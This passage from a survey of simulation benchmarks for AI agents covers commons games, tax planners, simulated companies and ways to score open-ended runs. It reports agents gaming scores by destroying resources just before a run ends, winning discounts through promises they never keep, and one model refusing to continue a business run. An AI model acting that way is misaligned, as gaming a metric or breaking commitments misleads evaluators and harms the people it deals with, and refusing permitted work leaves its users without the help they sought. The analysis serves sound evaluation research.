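GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested in 2024, keeping the resource alive to the end in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, while most of the smaller models destroyed the resource in the first month. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's agents. The experiments on causes remain more relevant. Agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk to each other. When a selfish newcomer joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell from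 53% to 33%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

In another experiment, the researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. Survival rose by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues took the idea from moral philosophy, where people test an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. But the sentence also gives the agent the sustainable limit, so the improvement may come as much from knowing that number as from moral reasoning. Prompt wording can also have a large effect. In *Theory of Scene*, agents that could not communicate raised their total harvest from 207 to 400 when the researchers changed only the reasoning steps in the prompt.

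Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. Every model passed or failed as it had in the original. Survival is an incomplete measure, however. In their runs, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o both kept the fish stock from collapsing for the full year, but GPT-4-turbo took 100% of the sustainable harvest and GPT-4o only 59%.

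They then rewrote the story and kept the mathematics. Five housemates now had to clear rubbish before it made the house unlivable.

| Model | Fishery: average months survived | Rubbish: average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Most of the models that emptied the lake almost at once kept the house habitable all year. The agents also discussed taking turns in the house, which they never did at the lake. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may treat losses differently from gains, or may have learned human habits of sharing chores from their training text. A model's score in the fishery does not reliably predict how it would manage a different shared resource, even one that follows the same equations.

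### Agents that write their own laws

In the original GovSim, the agents can only talk. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets them pass laws. An agent proposes a law as a short program that can limit catches, impose fines, move savings or expel a member. The software tests the law on a copy of the world and shows the voters a summary of its effects. If a majority approves, the law stays in force in later rounds.

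Each of the five agents now needs 7 units of fish a round, 35 in all. An agent that catches less uses up its savings and then drops out for good. Rehm compared a plentiful lake with two that shrink, and ran eight models with five seeds each. A run counts as a success if the community lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round by the end | Success without laws | Success with laws |
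|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there was enough fish, though the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. They hardly helped in the smallest lake, which by the end can feed four agents but not five. Laws whose preview named a member to be expelled made up 17% of all proposals, but the voters passed fewer than 2% of them.

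Letting the models reason at length before acting raised success in the smallest lake to 27.5%, and so did giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start. But every success with longer reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the eleven successes with a treasury kept all five.

Rehm also varied how the ballot presented a single expulsion law, collecting 2,382 votes. The law received 8% of votes when the expulsion took effect at once and the preview named the victim, and 55% when it took effect later, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. The written reasons for two thirds of the votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal, so voters had generally not overlooked it. What a ballot displays can therefore determine whether a simulated society passes a law that would save it.

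### A population drawn from the census

Testbeds can also use language models to play both the government and the citizens. Karten and colleagues created 100 workers, each a copy of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its own written biography. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. The researchers drew the workers' skills from American census data, and the resulting incomes closely match real ones. Another copy of the model acts as the planner, which reads how incomes and welfare responded to past taxes and proposes new rates.

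The planner's taxes produced 93% more social welfare than the actual US federal rates. A search that tried small changes to the planner's solution raised the gain to 114%. These very large gains depend on an assumption that can't come from census data. Each simulated worker judges whether the taxes are satisfactory, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of well-being. Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that an unsuitable rate in one bracket halves the worker's well-being. A planner that learns what satisfies the simulated workers will score well, whether or not real entrepreneurs and teachers feel that strongly.

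The researchers also let workers elect the planner. In a group of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, but it is familiar from human politics, so the model may have learned it from text. *TaxAgent* (2025), which tests another tax planner built on a language model, also reports greater equality with little loss of productivity, again in a simulated economy.

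### How far the builder decides the result

The main criticism of policy testbeds is that their results depend on behaviour the builder chose. The lending results changed with the cost of a default, the GovSim results with the story, and Rehm's votes with the ballot layout. Creager (2019) observes that papers on fairness over time tend to propose a model of how some population changes, show that a common rule causes unfairness in it, and offer a fairer rule. The same people therefore design both the model and the rule that does better in it. Creager recommends drawing each model as a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, so that readers can compare the assumptions.

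Testing a rule on old records assumes that nobody will respond to it, which is usually a worse guess than a rough model of how people will respond. The rough model may still be wrong, and builders have three ways of dealing with this uncertainty.

One is sensitivity analysis, which means varying the assumptions to see whether the verdict holds. *FairSense* (2025) automates this for lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing by simulating many possible histories for each combination of settings and working out which settings matter most for fairness. In the lake example, a rule of taking 50 tonnes a month and a rule of always leaving 50 tonnes in the water give the same catch if the fish double each month. If the fish multiply by only 1.8, the first rule empties the lake in the fourth month, after a total catch of 190 tonnes, while the second yields 490 tonnes over the year and can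 continue. A builder unsure of the breeding rate would therefore prefer the second rule. But sensitivity analysis can only vary what is already in the model.

Calibration, the second remedy, means fitting the model to real data. Liu and colleagues used real credit scores and repayment rates, and Karten and colleagues used real incomes. These data describe people before a new rule takes effect, but how they will react to it remains uncertain. Experiments with people can test that directly. In *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of their work, Zheng and colleagues reported that with simulated workers, the planner's taxes improved the balance of equality and productivity by 16% over the alternatives, including Saez's formula. With paid human participants as the workers, the balance was only about as good as under the formula, although the planner's taxes still did better on the welfare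 measure that favours low incomes.

The most defensible use of a testbed is to look for failures, because a warning needs only one plausible set of conditions in which the rule goes wrong, while a forecast has to be right about everything that matters. Liu and colleagues show that equal lending rates can hurt the people they are meant to help, and that a bank should check the repayment chances of the extra borrowers first. These lessons are useful even if a default doesn't lower a credit score by exactly 150 points. A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence about a rule. Dankloff points out in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* that most lending simulators assume people keep applying whatever happens, while real applicants may give up on a lender they consider unfair. A rule that drives them away could pass every test in such a simulator.

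## Simulated organisations run by language-model agents

Running an organisation requires many kinds of decisions, from how to answer a supplier's email to which product to improve, while the lending, tax and fishing testbeds require only one kind each round. Language-model agents can attempt all of these decisions, so researchers have built simulated companies and put a single model in charge for months or years of simulated time.

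The best-known early example is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gives an agent one vending machine and $500, and charges it $2 a day for the site. Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced this test with a harder one. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a start-up that does contract work for other firms. CEO-Bench, which simulates the software company described in the first section, and FM-Bench, which simulates football clubs, give the agent more to manage.

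| Test | Organisation and length of run | Starting money | How time advances | What the agent remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | One vending machine, up to 2,000 messages | $500 | Each action takes 5 minutes to 5 hours | The last 30,000 tokens (word fragments), plus notes |
| YC-Bench | Contract start-up, 1 year | $200,000 | To the next event | The last 20 turns, plus notes |
| CEO-Bench | Software start-up, 500 days | $1 million | One week at a time | Its own notes |
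| FM-Bench | Football club, 20 years | 100 million credits | To the next decision, about 19 a season | Its own notes |

### From one decision to the next

A run alternates between the agent's decisions and the simulator's calculations. In CEO-Bench, the agent takes over NovaMind, a company with no customers. Each week it can search the company's records, read complaints and competitors' announcements on a simulated social network, and change prices, advertising, research and customer support. It does this by writing short Python programs that call the 34 tools, so a single program can offer a different discount to each of a thousand customers. When the agent ends the week, the simulator determines who signed up, who cancelled, whether the service broke down and what everything cost. If the cash balance falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

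The other tests divide time differently. YC-Bench's clock jumps to the next event, such as payday or the point where a project is half finished. FM-Bench, by Wang and colleagues, stops the clock on 13 fixed dates each season and whenever something needs a decision, such as an offer for a player. The agent can then make any number of tool calls before restarting the clock. If it does nothing, offers lapse and the same team plays again.

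A vending machine also needs physical work, so the Vending-Bench agent writes instructions to a second AI agent that stands in for a human worker. This second agent can fill the machine, collect the cash and change the prices.

Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so designers have to decide what the agent carries forward. FM-Bench begins a fresh conversation at every stop. The agent receives a status report, a list of its last ten actions and a notebook that only it can write in. It can look up past results and transfers, but a plan to sell a newly signed player in two years is lost unless the agent writes it down. Wang and colleagues chose this design to test the model's own note-keeping, because a harness that summarised the history automatically would also have affected the scores.

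In all these tests, the agent can't see some important information. In FM-Bench, nobody knows a player's true ability, even at his own club. Scouts give estimates, and each scout has a permanent bias. If a scout always rates players five points too high, the average of a hundred of his reports will still be about five points too high, so the agent has to allow for the bias by comparing reports with results on the pitch.

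In YC-Bench, about a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer high fees, but the work at least triples once the agent accepts the job, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent loses 35% of the advertised fee if it misses the deadline. Since honest clients sometimes offer high fees too, the agent can identify the dishonest ones only from its record of failed jobs.

### Customers as formulas, suppliers as characters

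Somebody or something has to play the people an organisation deals with. The simplest method is a formula. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, a newer test with 20 vending machines, give every product in a machine an attraction:

attraction = base × √(share of machine filled) × min(1, units on show / 5) × (price / usual price)^−*e*

Here *e* measures how sensitive customers are to price. It ranges from 2.4 to 3.5 depending on the site, and the agent never sees it. The simulator adjusts the result for weather and holidays, then draws a random number of purchases. More attractive products are more likely to sell, and sales stop when the shelf is empty.

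Suppose a drink costs 6 yuan and usually sells for 10, and *e* is 3. At 11 yuan the profit on each can rises from 4 yuan to 5, but attraction falls by about a quarter. For every 100 cans the agent would have sold at 10 yuan, it now sells about 75 and makes a profit of about 375 yuan instead of 400. If the machine is only a quarter full, the attraction of everything in it halves.

CEO-Bench's customers follow the same kind of rules. Each has a budget and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. A customer chooses the plan that exceeds that minimum by the most, and cancels on the billing date if no plan reaches it. The agent can discover some of the 26 customer groups only by paying for market research.

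Formulas can also simulate people who react to the agent. In FM-Bench's transfer market, each rejected bid raises the price the seller secretly wants, and repeated deals with one club raise that club's prices. An agent that starts with a low bid and gradually increases it to find a seller's lowest price therefore drives that price up.

Vending-Bench uses a language model to simulate suppliers. The agent searches the real internet for wholesalers and emails them. If the address belongs to a real company, the software looks up facts about that company and GPT-4o writes a reply, which arrives the next day. To place an order, the agent has to give the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. For customers, GPT-4o generates a usual price, a normal level of sales and a price sensitivity once for each product, and a formula then uses these numbers to simulate purchases.

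A supplier played by a model can respond to anything the agent writes, whereas it would be hard to write a formula for all the ways an agent might bargain. The second version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, uses this heavily. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or advertise one deal and deliver another, and even the honest ones haggle. Deliveries run late, suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs based these additions on problems it had encountered with real vending machines.

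A supplier played by a language model may give discounts in return for promises the agent never keeps. According to The Decoder's June 2026 news article *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, CEO-Bench uses fixed rules partly because a simulated supplier in Vending-Bench can reward unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might get 20% off by promising to buy 10,000 cans next year. A real wholesaler would withdraw the discount when the orders failed to come. A model writing one reply at a time may never compare the promise with later orders, so the agent keeps the discount. With a formula, the designer can tie the discount to cans already bought.

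Persuasion is a real business skill, so a test can reasonably reward it, but the score should also reflect the consequences of broken promises. The software can check for these only if it records promises. Scores may also stop being comparable if a newer model replaces GPT-4o as the model playing the suppliers, because the new one could bargain harder.

Fixed rules limit the agent to actions the designers thought of. CEO-Bench reduces a product to a single quality score because its designers found no reliable way to judge proposals for new features. An agent therefore gets no credit for a good product idea. The benchmark also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance.

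A precise formula can still be wrong. Shi and colleagues fitted AutoVend to six months of records from 99 real machines. On weeks held back for checking, simulated total sales came within 0.7% of the real total. For single machines in single weeks, the errors added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for repeating the average of the previous four weeks. However, they set the price sensitivity *e* themselves rather than fitting it to data, and price is one of the main things the agent controls. Similarly, the census-based tax simulator used real incomes but an invented reaction to tax.

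Other agents can also play the rivals. In Andon Labs' Arena, several models operate vending machines at the same location, where they undercut each other's prices and sometimes trade. In FM-Bench's Arena, 15 models and one scripted manager run clubs in the same league. Opponents are then as capable as the models being tested, but each agent's score depends on which opponents it faces.

### Who made money

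Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original Vending-Bench, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. In its worst run it sold nothing. It treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI about the $2 fee still being charged to its account. Every model in the test had at least one run that went wrong, though usually less dramatically.

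The new version lasts a year and scores models only on the money they have in the bank. All models began with $500. On 23 September 2026, its leaderboard listed 63 models. GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. Andon Labs calculates that the record has risen by about $822 a month. The leading models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and they find good prices by haggling persistently or looking for better suppliers.

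AutoVend tested several models from the autumn of 2026. Its agents begin with 40,000 yuan and, over 180 days, choose what to stock from 1,372 products. They order stock three days ahead and pay 35 yuan each day they send someone to a machine. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan in cash and stock. GLM-5.3-Flash came second with 148,000, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 134,000, Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 103,000 and Kimi K3 with 92,000. All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple scripted manager.

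YC-Bench was harder for the models of early 2026. Of the 12 that He and colleagues tested, seven finished on average with less than their starting $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million with about an eleventh of Opus's model fees. GPT-5.4 also passed a million. The gap opened within about 60 days, because each finished job builds trust with the client, and full trust halves the work on later jobs. But working for one client slightly erodes trust with all the others, so a company that spreads its work evenly never gets this benefit. Every finished job also raises the wages of the employees who did it.

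The CEO-Bench results come from the July 2026 version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, who ran 16 models three times each and reported each model's best run.

| Model | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 |
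| Kimi K2.6 | $0.04 million | 0 |

Only the first three models ever finished with more than their starting $1 million, and all 16 did worse than a simple scripted player. Reporting only the best run makes erratic models look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Qwen survived every run but lost most of its money. Cash is also a poor measure of the company's condition. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 had no customers left midway through, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420.

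In June, The Decoder reported much larger figures from the earlier version, which are now out of date: $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. One of the Fable 5 runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two. In the July version, GPT-5.5 finishes its best run with $33,000. The scripted player earns $15.76 million in both versions, which suggests that the simulated market stayed much the same and that the change lies in how the agents were run.

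In FM-Bench, all 15 models kept their clubs going for 20 years in the solo track, where the other clubs follow scripts. The final score combines trophies, growth in the club's value and the value of its squad. The table shows results for some of the models in the solo track, averaged over three seeds, and in the Arena.

| Model | Solo score | Solo rank | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 | 1 | 1 |
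| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 | 4 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.2 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 | 15 | 14 |

In the best solo runs, where a model managed a club against scripted rivals, a club that got ahead went on to win the league every year. In the Arena, where models competed with each other, ten different models won the league at least once, and the champion kept the title in only 2 of 19 seasons because rivals bid for the best players. Fable 5 made more than four transfer offers a season against other models, compared with about one every two seasons against scripted clubs. The Arena results come from a single 20-year simulation, so small differences in rank there may be luck.

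Skill in one of these organisations does not seem to carry over reliably to another, so a model's football results are a poor guide to how well it would run a shop. Kimi K2.6 came second in the football league but lost 96% of NovaMind's money, and Opus 4.7 came third on the vending leaderboard but lost 93% of it. Across the eleven models that appear in both CEO-Bench and the solo track of FM-Bench, the rank correlation is only about 0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of that disagreement is noise, since a CEO-Bench rank depends on the best of three runs in one simulated market.

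### What the stronger runs did

Finding hidden information mattered in every test. In YC-Bench, half the models took jobs from dishonest clients more often than random picking would have. The three best models took such jobs a quarter as often as the next best model. They noticed that the amount of work had grown after they accepted a job, and wrote down a rule never to work for that client again. In CEO-Bench, each customer group responds best to one advertising channel. An agent that guessed would put 20% of its spending for a group into the best channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better, and three of the models that went bankrupt every time did worse.

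Chen and colleagues also asked the agents each week to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than the same three failing models. Good forecasts help because this business pays its costs before it receives revenue. An agent that can't tell a temporary dip from a shortage will either stop investing too soon or spend money it doesn't have. The two stronger models also wrote more contingency plans.

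They also spent more precisely. A software company can improve its product for everyone or for a particular group of customers, and competitors find targeted improvements harder to match. Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into targeted work, Opus 4.8 51%, Qwen 3.7 Max 25% and Grok 4.20 11%. This ordering matches the results, but the comparison covers only a handful of models. Targeting requires knowing the customers well, so it may reflect good information as much as it causes profit.

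In football, an agent can see the problem of an expiring contract years ahead. Fable 5 typically opened talks 18 months before a contract ended and left 4% of them until the last six months. Opus 4.8 typically opened them 10 months before and left 20% that late. One person who tried the game worked out that long contracts make sense because players improve and wages rise, so today's terms will look cheap later.

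Across the 15 models, the final score had a correlation of 0.45 with early renewal and −0.50 with leaving cash idle. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.52 in either direction to pass the usual test for statistical significance, so neither result is firm. The idle-cash correlation also arises partly because the scoring formula discounts large cash reserves. Wang and colleagues describe these patterns as correlational and suggest experiments that would test for causes, such as giving an agent a ready-made plan.

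None of the models learned to price players well. The typical model made 30 offers for every player it signed and Fable 5 made 9, while a script that could read the sellers' hidden prices needed one offer per signing.

An agent's level of activity is a poor guide to its performance. In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.7 responded to setbacks by cutting costs and waiting, which kept the company in business in two runs out of three but never made it profitable. In the football Arena, Gemini 3 Flash took twice as many actions as the winner and led the league in year five, but finished 13th. Token use also had no clear relation to a model's football score.

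AutoVend shows how doing well on one measure can mean doing worse on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and set prices closest to the best ones for the products it had, but its machines were empty on a quarter of all machine-days. GPT-6.1 Sol set by far the worst prices on the same measure, forgoing about 30 yuan per machine per day, but still made more than four times as much profit as Claude Sonnet 5.5 because its machines were well stocked with products people wanted. An evaluator who added up separate scores for each skill might easily have ranked the less profitable agent higher.

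Some failures begin with the instructions, so YC-Bench partly measures whether a model will depart from the advice in its prompt. The prompt advises the agent to run several jobs at once when possible, but also states that employees divide their time between their jobs. Suppose two jobs would each take the whole staff 10 days, and each has to be finished within 15 days of acceptance. An agent that accepts both at once finishes them on day 20, and both are late. If it accepts the second only after finishing the first, both are on time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked this out and wrote itself a rule to take one job at a time, but on the next turn it accepted four. It averaged seven jobs at once and went bankrupt in two of its three runs, while Opus 4.6 averaged two jobs at once.

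### The effect of the harness

Every result so far is for a model working inside a particular harness. Chen and colleagues built a minimal harness for CEO-Bench. It gives the model a terminal and a notes file, and clears everything else at the start of each simulated week. When they instead ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, both models acted less often and earned less. The researchers suspect that the programs' built-in instructions, written for software engineering, were the cause, but they could not confirm this because they could not see all the details.

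*FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026), another football-management test, made a more systematic comparison. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each managed clubs in four harnesses, with the same four starting situations and eight seeds. The simplest harness showed the model the current situation, accepted one action and kept no memory. The others were Claude Code, Codex and a small coding agent called Pi. Zang expressed league points in standard deviations of a simple scripted manager's results.

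| Harness | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, no memory | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Pi | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Claude Code | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Codex | 1.15 | 1.14 |

Changing the harness moved the score by up to 0.48, while switching between Flash and Pro moved it by at most 0.09. The estimates are noisy, especially for Pro, whose gain with Claude Code is smaller than its margin of error. Flash and Pro also come from the same family, and the choice of model can matter just as much as the harness when the models are less similar. In the simple harness, GPT-5.6 scored only 0.08 as a manager, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61.

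Claude Code and Codex helped in this test and hurt in CEO-Bench. The two findings are compatible because the baselines differed. Zang compared these programs with a harness that had no memory, and Chen and colleagues compared them with one they had designed for running a company for 500 days.

When GPT-5.6 only picked the team and bought players, it skipped 1.1% of its decisions and earned 58 points a season. When Zang also had it sell players and set budgets, it skipped 58% of its decisions, including routine team decisions it had handled well before, and earned 47 points. It made no invalid moves in either role. Zang ran GPT-5.6 only in the simple harness, so nobody knows whether it would have skipped as many decisions, and scored as low, in Codex.

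One setting can favour some models over others. He and colleagues varied how many recent turns an agent could see in YC-Bench, from 20 to 50. With 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini earned 123% more and Gemini 3 Flash 27% more. GPT-5.4 did best with 20. With 30, it never learned to accept a job, assign staff and start work in a single turn, and it completed less than half as many jobs. These are averages of three runs, so the exact percentages may not hold, but giving every model the same harness does not make a comparison neutral. A firm choosing a model for a job of this kind would learn most by testing each candidate in the harness the firm plans to use.

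## Scoring a job that has no end

A manager who takes 50 tonnes of fish from the lake every month catches 600 tonnes in a year and leaves the lake able to refill. Fish left after the last catch don't count toward the score, so a manager who does the same for 11 months and then takes all 100 tonnes in the twelfth scores higher, with 650 tonnes, despite destroying the fishery. This is the highest possible score, because the lake starts with 100 tonnes and grows by at most 50 between catches, which adds at most 550 over the year.

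Emptying the lake just before the run ends is an end-of-run effect, meaning behaviour that raises the score only because measurement is about to stop. A longer run makes the relative gain smaller but doesn't remove it. Over 120 months, the lake's only manager gains less than 1% by emptying it at the end (6,050 tonnes instead of 6,000), which is still enough to come first.

The stopping point also affects the ranking of agents that do nothing unusual at the end. In one of the simulated football worlds that Wang and colleagues built for FM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first after five and ten years but 12th of 15 models after twenty. Claude Fable 5 was fifth after five years and first after twenty.

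### Companies that ended without customers

CEO-Bench scores an agent by how much cash the software company it runs, NovaMind, has on day 500, so customers and reputation count only if the agent has turned them into money by then. In their best runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers midway through the run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the final week.

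Winding down can be good management. NovaMind's competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, so a customer may eventually cost more to keep than he pays. As the end approaches, an agent also has reason to cancel research that would pay off only after day 500. But the approaching end doesn't explain having no customers on day 420. Customers pay every 30 days, so a profitable customer would have added to the final balance at least twice more. Either the customers had become unprofitable, or the company had failed to keep profitable ones.

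The records suggest that Opus 4.8 was losing customers in large numbers. Chen and colleagues reproduce a program it wrote on day 231, which counted about 16,000 customers whose bills had come due, of whom about 13,700 had cancelled. By then, Opus had turned from growth to collecting what it could from existing customers. The program's figures don't show whether Opus's cutbacks caused the cancellations or were a response to them.

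Final cash did not require a wind-down. The scripted player, which beat every model, kept its daily budgets for development and advertising unchanged until the last day. (Its designers had picked the best of 24 versions of the script on the same seed, so it had an advantage.)

Fable 5 also prepared for the end. On day 469, with $12.59 million and about 7,000 customers, it forecast that weekly spending on operations would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 by the last week. Its central estimate was a gain of only about $16,000 over that time. These customers were barely covering their costs, so a buyer might not have paid much for them. But a score based on final cash would also have included no credit for 7,000 loyal and profitable customers.

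Two further experiments could separate good management from an artefact of the score. One would double the length of the run. If Sol's customers still disappeared around day 420, the end of the test could hardly be the reason. The other would hand every company to the same scripted manager on day 500 and run the simulator for another year, to show the condition in which each agent had left its company. Chen and colleagues tried only a shorter run, of 50 days, in which no model finished with more cash than it started with.

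### Discounted sums and long-run averages

Reinforcement learning has two standard ways to score a task that never ends. The more common one is the discounted sum. If *C*₁ is the catch in the first month, *C*₂ the catch in the second, and so on, the score is

*C*₁ + γ*C*₂ + γ²*C*₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a tonne caught next month counts as 0.9 of a tonne caught now. The sum stays finite even if the fishing goes on forever: taking 50 tonnes a month is worth 500, and emptying the lake at once is worth 100.

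An evaluator still has to stop the run somewhere, which brings back the end-of-run effect in a weaker form. Over 12 months with γ = 0.9, the sustainable plan scores 359 and the plan with the final raid scores 374.

Discounting can also make destroying a resource the best-scoring plan, even when the job has no end in sight. This doesn't happen with the lake because its fish double every month, so leaving them in the water scores higher whenever γ is above one half. Timber in a forest might grow by only 1% a month. A tonne left standing then becomes 1.01 tonnes next month, which count as only 0.91 of a tonne at γ = 0.9, so the best-scoring plan is to fell everything today. The same is true at γ = 0.98. *EVAL* (2025), a paper on learning methods, warns that discounting can lead to disastrous outcomes in long-term tasks. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes the discount factor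 as a setting that researchers have to tune and that usually corresponds to nothing in the world. An evaluator can sometimes give it a meaning, such as an interest rate or the chance that the business will close, but people living downhill from the forest might object to a rate that its owner might accept.

A discounted sum also depends heavily on where the run begins, a drawback noted in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025). *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that the starting state deserves no special treatment in an endless task, since the system may never return to it. The paper proposes averaging the discounted sum over the states that a decision rule visits in the long run. Once the system has settled, every month brings the same reward on average, *r*. The averaged sum is then *r* +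 γ*r* + γ²*r* + …, which equals *r*/(1 − γ). Every rule's score contains the same factor 1/(1 − γ), so the ranking depends only on *r*, whatever the discount factor.

This *r* is the long-run average reward, the value that

(*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₜ) / *t*

approaches as the number of months *t* grows. It is 50 for the sustainable plan and 0 for any plan that ever empties the lake, however late.

The long-run average ignores everything temporary. A manager who leaves the boats idle for ten years and then takes 50 tonnes a month also has an average of 50, even though a village that lived on the fish would have gone ten years without them. Evaluators also can't observe an infinite run. In a 12-month test, the manager who empties the lake in the last month averages 54.2 tonnes a month, more than the lake can sustain. If an evaluator leaves the last month out of the average, that manager and the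 one who fishes sustainably both score 50. But an agent that knows which months count will empty the lake in the last month that counts.

### Putting a value on what is left

An evaluator can instead keep the fixed end date and add a terminal value, which is a value for the state in which the agent leaves the system:

score = total catch + value of the final state.

Suppose every tonne of fish left in the lake after the last catch earns *p* tonnes of credit. If *p* is 1, the two managers tie at 650. If *p* is 0.9, the raid wins by 650 to 645. If *p* is 1.5, the sustainable manager beats the raid by 675 to 650, but a manager who catches nothing in the last month leaves 100 tonnes and scores 700. That rewards hoarding, because the lake needs only 50 tonnes to refill. A better formula would give a high value to the first 50 tonnes and none to the rest, but the evaluator has to know how the fish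 breed to write it.

Companies are harder to value than lakes. Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, had eight companies compete in one market for 500 days and scored each of them with

final cash + resale value of stock − starting value.

The starting value was $516,000, nearly all of it cash. Goodwill, know-how, production capacity and unfinished projects add nothing to the final value. The larger innovation projects typically take between 45 and 150 days, so an agent that begins one in the last month will probably pay for it and get no credit. Leftover stock was the one item Yan and colleagues did value. Removing it from all 216 company results left the ranking unchanged, so it evidently mattered little in this market. The check can't show what would have happened if customers' goodwill had counted.

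If a scripted successor runs the company after the agent leaves, as suggested above for NovaMind, the evaluation doesn't need a pricing formula. The company's measured value then depends on the successor's skill. A poor successor would waste a good customer base, and the agent that built it would score no better than other agents.

### An end the agent cannot see

An agent can't plan for an end date it doesn't know. But keeping a fixed date secret may not work for long, because benchmark papers report how long their runs last, and later models may train on those papers.

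A random end is safer. Suppose that after each month's catch the run stops with probability *q*. The chance of reaching the second month is 1 − *q*, the chance of reaching the third is (1 − *q*)², and so on, so the expected total is

*C*₁ + (1 − *q*)*C*₂ + (1 − *q*)²*C*₃ + ….

This is the discounted sum again, with γ equal to 1 − *q*. A random end therefore gives an agent a reason to preserve the lake's fast-growing fish stock, but the same reason as before to fell the slow-growing forest. If *q* is one twelfth, runs last 12 months on average. The expected catch is 600 tonnes under the sustainable plan and only 408 tonnes under a plan to empty the lake in month 12, because many runs end before the lake is emptied and those that continue afterwards have no fish left to catch.

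The drawback is that the total catch mostly reflects how long a run happens to last, since one run in twelve stops after the first month and about 4% go on for more than three years. Evaluators can reduce this problem by drawing a list of end dates in advance and using it for every agent, but they still need many runs, which is expensive when a model writes thousands of words of reasoning for each month.

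### Survival and safe limits

A survival score counts the periods before the system collapses, as GovSim does for its shared lake. This rewards inactivity, because a manager who never fishes keeps the lake full and gets the top score. In CEO-Bench, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, so a survival score would rank them first even though all three lost most of their money. They would rank above Fable 5, which lasted 462 days on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which lasted 294.

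Survival works better as a condition than as a goal. The evaluator can ask for the largest total catch among plans that leave at least 50 tonnes in the water after every catch, including the last. This rules out the raid and makes 600 the best permitted total.

The evaluator has to know where to set the limit, but it can be slightly wrong without much harm. If the evaluator sets it at 40 tonnes by mistake, the best plan takes 610 tonnes and leaves 40, which double to 80, and a sensible successor can have the lake full again a month later. By contrast, a terminal value that is slightly too low, such as the 0.9 above, makes it worth taking every fish. But limits protect only what the evaluator thought to include, so an agent that has to keep 50 tonnes of fish in the water may still let the boats rot.

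The table applies these scores to the two managers.

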